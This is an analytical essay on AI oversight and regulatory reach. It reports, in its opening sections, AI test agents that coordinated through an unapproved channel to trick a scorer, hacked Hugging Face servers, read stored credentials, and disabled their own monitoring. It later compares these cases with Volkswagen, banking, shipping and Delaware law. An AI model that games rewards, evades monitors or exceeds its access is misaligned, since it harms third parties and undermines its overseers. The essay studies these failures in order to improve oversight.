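A monitor is often an AI model itself. One monitor, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.4, has reviewed tens of millions of interactions with the company's internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. It flags actions that depart from what the user wanted or break company policy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists four kinds of material that a developer can show a monitor, including the "chain of thought", the working that a reasoning model writes down before it acts.

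| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as commands and file changes | What the agent did | A harmful plan may consist of harmless-looking steps |
| Outputs, such as the final answer | What the agent told the user | The answer may leave things out |
| Chain of thought | What the agent is about to try, and why | The model may not write down everything that matters |
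| Activity inside the neural network | Reasoning that never appears in the text | It is hard to interpret |

Some monitors check each of an agent's steps before the computer carries it out, which can prevent harm but slows the work. Others read a copy of the agent's record, which causes less delay but may leave the agent running until somebody responds. When a monitor raises an alarm, it may simply log the event, or it may page staff, block the step or shut the agent down.

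Anyone who can edit the code that launches an agent can usually leave the monitor out, whether that is a research team in a hurry or an agent with permission to change the code. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that newer models are also becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning because more of their thinking stays out of the text. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The company already runs monitors based on this research, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

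### Why partial coverage binds so little

An agent can relocate by moving its work from one computing environment to another. If it has access to a second machine, it loses almost nothing by working there, whereas an engineer who resigns gives up colleagues and a shipowner pays for a new registration. L is therefore close to zero, and by the opening section's formula an order binds only if r is close to 1. As an invented example, if an agent loses 0.1 by moving and the same order applies in 90 per cent of the places it could go, the order binds only if its burden on the agent is no more than 1.

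The value of r depends on whether a system has a monitor, whether the monitor notices the violation, and whether somebody acts on the alarm. If 90 per cent of systems have monitors and each of the other two steps happens nine times out of ten, r is only about 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Gaps in monitoring matter more when there are many agents. Suppose 20 agents each try the same forbidden action in a randomly chosen environment, and monitors cover 90 per cent of environments. The chance that all 20 attempts are monitored is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the agents can share what they find, one unmonitored attempt may be enough for all of them.

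Agents seldom choose where they work. Staff decide where to run a test and which monitors to attach, so a gap in coverage usually begins with a human decision. In July 2026, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors had never covered the agents' tests, so the agents did not have to escape those monitors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Such tests help decide a model's risk level under the company's Preparedness Framework. An internal research model, never intended for release, caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

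Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request and counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part.

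The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached accounts at two other services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

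Warnings had begun in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents using the unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the tests. According to the company's report, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, the responders advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

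OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the channel or understand its significance. Others at the company knew about it, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether to continue. Similarly, JPMorgan's risk staff recorded the traders' limit breaches but did not get anyone to stop the traders.

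Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down, KQED reported. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. By 20 July, about a week after the attack, investigators had connected that activity to Hugging Face. In California's account, however, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In either case, the 16 July disclosure probably helped investigators make the connection.

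### What the missing monitors might have caught

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but none of these tests, which gave capable models a reason to attack computer systems. Average coverage across the company would still have been high.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see what they were capable of. That is a fair reason to remove a filter that refuses dangerous requests, since the filter would hide the ability being tested. But a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without affecting its score, and it needs to intervene only if the agent leaves the test, so there is little reason to remove it.

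OpenAI later ran its monitors on the records of the incident and concluded that the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the most direct evidence that wider coverage would have helped, but it comes from the company itself. The test may also overstate how well the monitor would have performed, because OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident while investigating it. People would still have had to act on an earlier alarm, and those who received the alarm in June let the tests continue.

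Besides monitoring, the agents also lacked the instructions and supporting software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI found that agents taking the same test with these protections could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. The protections make an agent less likely to attempt misbehavior, whether or not it is monitored.

The agents' tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these 22 per cent accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed in the unapproved channel. An agent trained to earn rewards forfeits the whole reward if it stays within the rules on an unsolvable problem, so C is high. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely. If this works, C will fall, and agents will be more likely to obey even an overseer with a low ceiling.

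### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about.

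Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

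Pusateri is right that others have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and attributes them partly to the company's own failures of operational security. That the problem is common to the industry is more reason to monitor such tests. OpenAI itself has written that the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

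California's case on foreseeability is weaker than its wording suggests. The staff who saw the June alarm knew that agents were misusing internal systems, which is less than knowing that hundreds of them would attack another company. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, since an agent opening a forbidden web page and the attack on Hugging Face might each count as one.

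In a letter led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 other states asked OpenAI for the simpler remedy of halting the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could control them. A halt would also have kept OpenAI from measuring dangerous abilities during that time, and it needs those measurements to choose safeguards. A court order requiring monitors on every such test would let the measurements continue, and OpenAI could not drop the requirement when it became inconvenient.

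### Volkswagen and testing on the road

Car regulators had already faced the problem of checking one place while the activity goes on in another. For decades they approved cars by measuring exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed speed pattern. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised this test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On American roads, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

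The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 the engineers reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, far exceeded emissions limits. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall, but California's regulators kept testing. The company admitted cheating on emissions tests in September 2015, while the authorities were refusing to approve its 2016 models.

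The European Union now also tests cars on the road. It had begun preparing the road test before the scandal, but the scandal gave the plan much more political support. The test has applied to new models since September 2017 and to all new cars since September 2019. Regulators at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later lowered that allowance. Roadside measurements in several European cities have since found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones that had to meet the same laboratory limit. This is good evidence that checking an activity where it happens can change it, although the road test covers only certain temperatures and driving styles.

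Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, while nobody has shown that OpenAI left its tests unmonitored for that purpose. Volkswagen's cars also performed well in the laboratory and badly outside it, whereas OpenAI gave the models it sold to the public stronger protections than it gave the models in its laboratory. In both cases, results from the supervised setting wrongly reassured people about the unsupervised one.

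OpenAI has also found that tests before release can miss what happens in ordinary use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that staff had begun to use internally. The model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end, and then restored limited use.

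### Monitoring by default

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the rule covers all use with tools. Teams therefore no longer have to remember to request a monitor for a dangerous test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed during development at 20 per cent. That is a large enough increase for research teams to start asking for exemptions.

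Full coverage has the best evidence of the possible repairs. OpenAI's retrospective test supports it, allowing for hindsight, and Europe's road tests support the general idea. Neither can show how well a monitor works once models write down less of their reasoning.

### Control outside the team being watched

The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October could change the software that was supposed to oversee them. An obvious solution is to keep the monitor's code, credentials and records where neither the agents nor the researchers running them can alter those files. Engineers would lose some time, because ordinary repairs sometimes require changes to the monitor, which another team would have to approve.

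The incidents are good evidence that letting agents edit their own monitors is unsafe. The case for also taking control away from the research team is less direct. It comes mostly from banking, where companies with stronger and more independent risk management had smaller extreme losses. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, but it did not say in its August statement whether those people will be independent of the researchers.

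### A duty to stop

In June, the tests continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop them. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Port inspectors similarly hold an unsafe ship until the owner has repaired it.

Under such a rule, false alarms would interrupt harmless work. Suppose a monitor reviews 10 million sessions, 100 of them dangerous. If it catches 95 of those and also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, staff receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the 95 real ones. If every alarm stopped the work, researchers would soon press for a less sensitive monitor. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to limit the duty to the most severe alarms, though somebody still has to decide what counts as severe.

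An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. Not For Private Gain reports more than 17,000 individual actions in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. At that average rate, agents would take about 140 actions in the 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically. The June decision supports a duty to stop, but it is a single case, and the 30-minute rule has no public record yet.

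### Reporting to outsiders

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. In September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a little-used German software wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

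These cases and Volkswagen's are fairly strong evidence that outsiders find things that a company misses or keeps to itself. A duty to report would let other laboratories check for the same fault sooner, but the cases do not show that it would prevent incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may also not cover the internal model that did most of the work in July.

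Outside investigators also need some say over what they examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That left the warnings in May and the decision of 27 June to OpenAI's own investigation, which the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee was to oversee.

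## What the cases share, where they differ and which designs held

| Overseer | What it controlled | Route taken | Cost of leaving | Did oversight follow? | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Choice of chief executive | Staff threatened to join Microsoft | Low | No | Board backed down | Agreements with two states, which don't cover staff |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Brand and social mission | Unilever gave the Israeli business to its licensee | Low | No | Sales continued | Removal clauses, proposed for later companies |
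| JPMorgan's risk staff | Trading limits | Traders stayed and got round the limits | Almost nil | No | Loss of at least $6.2 billion | Risk chiefs with access to the board |
| Flag states | A ship's registration | Change of flag | Low | Not at first | Lax registers attracted bad ships | Shared port inspections |
| BCCI's supervisors | One part of the bank each | Bank split itself between two countries | High in London | Only once they acted together | Years of hidden fraud | One supervisor for the whole group |
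| Countrywide's bank supervisors | Its bank licence | Change of licence | Low | Partly | A new supervisor shortly before the crisis | Limits on switching while under an order |
| American audit inspectors | Listings in New York | China withheld files; some companies delisted | High for private firms, low for state ones | Not after delisting | Inspections began in 2022 | Threat of a trading ban |
| EU and state AI regulators | Sales and developers' conduct | Late releases; models kept for internal use | High for main products | Yes, for products sold there | Main products stayed | Some duties for internal models |
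| Beijing, over Manus | Founders and backers with ties to China | Move to Singapore and sale to Meta | Low | Yes | Sale undone | None needed |
| American export officials, 1990s | Exporters of encryption | Foreigners made their own | High for exporters | No | Most limits dropped in 2000 | Controls on chips, for AI |
| OpenAI's automated monitors | The systems they ran on | Staff ran tests outside the main monitoring | Almost nil | No | Break-in at Hugging Face | Monitoring by default |

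Most of these overseers kept all their formal authority but lost control of the activity when it moved somewhere they had no power over.

The table overrepresents disputes over oversight. Courts, legislatures and journalists left good records of these cases because something went wrong, and people seldom investigate an order that everybody obeyed. Anthropic's trust has no row because nobody has openly tried to get round it. In an invented example, overseers issue 1,000 unwelcome orders. Parties quietly obey 960 and publicly contest the other 40, and the overseers lose 30 of those disputes. Anyone who studied only the disputes would think that 75 per cent of orders fail, when the true figure is 3 per cent.

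An overseer who expects to lose may never issue the order, so the cases can also make oversight look more effective than it is. For ships and banks, whose inspectors demand thousands of routine corrections a year, the uncounted successes probably matter more than the unissued orders. For young boards and safety teams, the unissued orders may well matter more, though nobody has counted either.

### Six designs and their records

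An overseer has leverage when its approval brings something the party can't get elsewhere. The American audit inspectors are the best example, since they got access only after Congress threatened a trading ban. This leverage is weaker over parties that don't need what the overseer offers. PetroChina could do without a New York listing, and a sanctioned tanker can do without the port of Rotterdam. The parties that leave are often the ones the overseer most wanted to inspect. The leverage can also belong to somebody else, as it did to Microsoft at OpenAI in 2023. A board could try to make itself more effective by gaining its own control over computing power or a model's weights, but its mistakes would then be more dangerous.

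A rule can also keep applying to a party that moves. Port inspectors apply the same treaties to ships under any flag, and OpenAI would still answer to a judge in San Francisco if it moved to Texas. Beijing got Manus back without any such clause because the founders and their backers still had so much in China. But these rules tend to reach less far in practice than on paper. State and federal examiners rated the same American banks differently on the same scale, and a ship flying a false flag belongs to no register. Extending a rule across borders also requires overseers to agree, and the Basel Committee achieved that for banks only after BCCI had collapsed.

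The limit on changing licence during a dispute, in section 612 of the Dodd–Frank Act, imposes little burden because banks that aren't in a dispute can still move. The argument for it is stronger than the evidence, since it would probably not have stopped Countrywide. Company law has a milder version. A company that converts under Delaware law remains liable for what it did before, so existing claims survive the move and only later disputes fall under the new law. Tian (2026) reported in *Delaware’s federal court forced litigation funders into the open* that on 4 November 2026 the trading firm Virtu announced it was moving from Delaware to Texas while a suit against it was pending in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

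Independent income and staff affect whether the overseer is willing to issue an order even if the party then leaves, but they don't affect L or r. The evidence from banking mildly favours this design, but independence doesn't give an overseer knowledge or the power to enforce its orders. Ben & Jerry's directors were about as independent as directors can be, and Unilever bypassed them. OpenAI's nonprofit has plenty of money but, as far as the public can tell, no full-time staff for its safety committee. An overseer whose income and staff nobody can cut is also hard to correct, which is Fried and Reiter's worry about mission guardians.

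The case for covering every place where the work can be done rests on BCCI, Europe's road tests for diesel cars and the monitors that OpenAI ran over its own records after the July break-in. All three suggest that the trouble occurred in the gaps in oversight. But full coverage is expensive, and new places keep appearing. It also doesn't help if nobody acts in time on what the overseer sees, as happened at JPMorgan.

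Requiring notice of a move is the least burdensome design but, on its own, the weakest. OpenAI's notice to California is useful because the attorney general can go to court before the move. Countrywide announced its change of licence months ahead, but this made no difference because nobody had both a reason and the power to object.

Port inspection and the audit law have the best records, but in both cases success meant that some parties left oversight altogether.

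### Why reach often matters more than the cost of leaving

Withholding something the party needs raises L. Rules that follow the party, and coverage of every place it could go, extend r. A temporary bar on moving raises L if the party must stay, and extends r if the party may leave but the order goes with it. Some arrangements do both. Port inspection extends r to shipowners who change flag, and raises L for those considering giving up European trade.

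The costliest order that binds is L/(1 − r), so doubling L always doubles it. Halving the gap between r and 1 doubles it too, and the longer the reach already is, the smaller the step needed to do that. With invented figures:

| Starting point | Largest binding order | After doubling L | After adding 0.08 to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4, r = 0.1 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| L = 4, r = 0.9 | 40 | 80 | 200 |

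An overseer with almost no reach should therefore work on L first. One that already covers most of the places a party could go gains far more by covering the last few. The Paris MoU's members are roughly in this position, as is an AI company that monitors most of its agents.

Reach can also apply to a single order, an advantage the arithmetic leaves out. A bank that remains bound by one enforcement order after changing supervisors still escapes everything else it disliked about the old one. A high L, by contrast, holds people under every order the overseer gives, including foolish ones, and overseers usually raise it by paying people to stay or by hurting those who leave.

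Neither L nor r has any effect on replication, as American officials found with encryption.

### Ships, staff and software

A port authority can hold a ship until the owner repairs it. Nobody may hold an engineer that way, because American courts don't order people to keep working for an employer. A company can raise L only through pay, unvested shares or work that people don't want to abandon. Beijing reportedly did stop two of Manus's founders from leaving China, but that is a reason to limit overseers' powers rather than a design to copy.

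The inequality doesn't fit software, for a different reason. It assumes that a party has to choose between staying and leaving, but a copy of an AI model can run elsewhere while the original remains under oversight. A ship can't be in two places, so an inspector who detains it has all of it. The overseer of an AI model has to guard the weights before the first copy gets out, or else control something that can't be copied, such as chips.

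Port inspectors also rely on a ship's history, which stays with the ship when it changes flag. A newly started agent has no history to protect. A record shared by all copies of a model might partly serve the same purpose, but only the developer would have a reason to care about it, so the penalty for a bad record would have to fall on the developer.

### The case for letting people leave

Leaving can be a problem for oversight, but it is also one of the few checks on an overseer that is bad or has been captured by the people it should restrain. Foreign competition, for example, helped to end the encryption controls when argument alone had not.

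The economist Charles Tiebout gave the general case in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Towns offer different mixtures of taxes and services, and households move to the one that suits them. Their moves show what they want better than votes do, and a town that wastes its taxes loses residents. Tiebout explicitly assumed that households can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from, and that no town's policies affect its neighbours.

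How far the argument applies to oversight depends on that last assumption. A family that picks a town with poor schools bears the consequences itself, whereas a shipowner who picked a lax flag left much of the risk to the coast of Brittany. Letting people leave is a good way to discipline an overseer when those who leave bear the consequences of the laxer rule, but a poor one when the overseer exists to protect others.

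Company law looks like a favourable case, because investors choose which shares to buy. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs relations between its directors and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom by pleasing managers. The legal scholar Roberta Romano responded in *Law as a Product* (1985) and later work. She argued that if a state's law let managers cheat, investors would pay less for shares in its companies, which would then pay more to raise capital and be more likely to be taken over. Managers would therefore want law that investors trust. Romano also counted Delaware's dependence on company fees as a strength, because a state that relies on that income has a strong reason to maintain its law.

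That is the opposite of the usual complaint about supervisors funded by fees. Romano's critics, notably Lucian Bebchuk, replied that managers and controlling shareholders decide whether to propose a move. Where their interests differ from those of other investors, a state that wants the fees will favour the managers and controlling shareholders, because they can take the fees elsewhere.

### Delaware after the Musk ruling

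Delaware has tested the two views since 2024. According to O'Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, the Court of Chancery found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla and had failed to prove that his 2018 pay award, initially valued at about $56 billion, was entirely fair to the company. It cancelled the award. Richard Tornetta, the shareholder who had sued, owned nine shares.

Tesla's shareholders approved its move to Texas that June. The pay case stayed in Delaware, but later disputes would not. In 2025 Texas let companies set a minimum holding for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla set its own at 3 per cent, a stake then worth more than $30 billion. A shareholder in Tornetta's position now has practically none of the old protection.

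Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. Before then, a controlling shareholder who did business with the company could be sure of avoiding the court's strictest review only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved. Now either approval is enough, except when the controller is taking the company private, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, writes that it passed amid concern that companies might relocate, and that its supporters stressed protecting franchise revenues. Tian (2026) writes in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court* that company fees rival personal income tax as Delaware's main source of revenue.

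The state's Supreme Court moved in a similar direction. When the travel company Tripadvisor wanted to leave for Nevada, the Court of Chancery held that its strictest standard should apply to the move, but the Supreme Court reversed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lessons from ExxonMobil*. The reversal made leaving easier for every company with a controlling shareholder. In December 2025 the justices restored Musk's award without deciding whether it had been fair. They gave the plaintiff $1 in damages and cut his lawyers' $345 million fee, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). In February 2026 they upheld Senate Bill 21, including its application to past deals.

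Fear of departures may not explain these rulings. Cancelling the award would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work, which is a respectable reason to reverse on the remedy alone. Still, in *Open for Business*, Bell and colleagues interpret the decisions as part of an effort by courts and legislature to protect the state's pro-business reputation.

Whether the concessions kept companies in Delaware depends on which companies one counts. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) covers large public companies that change their state of incorporation. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later*, from a law firm whose partners helped write the new Texas law, includes companies going public. Verstein (2026), in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, counts every new corporation, most of them private.

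| Measure for Delaware | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Large public companies gained or lost by moves (Analysis Group) | Gain of 4, 2022–2023 | Loss of 11, January 2024 to June 2025 |
| Share of companies going public (Foley & Lardner) | About 80–93% over most of a decade | About 62% in 2025 |
| New corporations per week (Verstein) | 1,090, 2020–2024 | About 1,400 in 2025 |

Private companies supply about two thirds of Delaware's revenue from incorporations, so the state has lost much less than the headlines suggest. Verstein does not credit Senate Bill 21 with the increase, because it began before the bill was announced. The bill also did not stop public companies from leaving. Foley & Lardner counted about 49 proposals to leave between January 2024 and March 2026 and saw no real slowdown after the bill passed. In the 2026 annual meeting season, 20 companies proposed leaving Delaware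 and 13 proposed moving there, while proposals to move to Texas rose from two to 16, according to Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 1* (2026). Delaware's share of companies going public, excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses, recovered slightly to 67 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited by Jenkins (2026) in *IPOs*.

One reason is that the bill addressed only some of what companies disliked. *The State of US Reincorporations* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, 2026) found that half of the existing companies that proposed a change of state in the second half of 2025 cited Delaware's taxes and fees. Delaware can't cut these much without losing the revenue it is trying to protect.

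Romano's argument depends on investors having a real say in the move, and judging by the votes, they often don't. Revell (2026), in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*, reported that Dell's move won 97 per cent approval, but the company's founder holds a very large block of votes. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held no meeting because its controlling shareholder could consent in writing. Morrison (2026), in *Shareholder Approval Is Not Guaranteed for Texas and Nevada Reincorporations*, reported that at five sizeable companies with widely spread shares, support averaged only 53 per cent of all shares, and two proposals fell short of a majority. That average counts unvoted shares as opposition, so it understates support among those who voted. Support also isn't limited to insiders, since some of the largest fund managers, including BlackRock and State Street,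 backed big moves to Texas in 2026.

In its *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026), Alliance Advisors expects moves to Texas to remain mostly limited, for now, to companies with ties to the state or high insider ownership. A shareholder vote lets outside investors make it harder for a company to leave, but a controlling shareholder doesn't need their support.

The Court of Chancery has put up some resistance. In October 2026 it barred the internet company Cloudflare from a restructuring meant to preserve its founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the court found a reasonable chance that shareholders would prove the committee of directors had acted to appease the founders. Tian objects that the court found those directors independent and careful but then used the words "good faith" to take back what Senate Bill 21 had granted.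 Cloudflare has permission to seek an immediate appeal, and a hearing on a similar plan at Meta is due in January, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

On balance, Delaware's legislature gave in. It relaxed the rule for the people most able to move their companies elsewhere, partly to protect the state's income. The new rule may still be better, because requiring two approvals was demanding and lawsuits also cost shareholders money. But we would need evidence that outside investors in controlled companies do better under the new rule to call it an improvement, and it has been in place for less than two years, which is too short to tell.

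The companies that left can't be sure of keeping what they moved for either. Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026. *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg column in Newsday, predicts this will weaken the technology executives who want insiders to make all the decisions. Hinojosa would need the legislature to change the 2025 law, but the governor appoints the judges of the state's new business court, who serve two-year terms.
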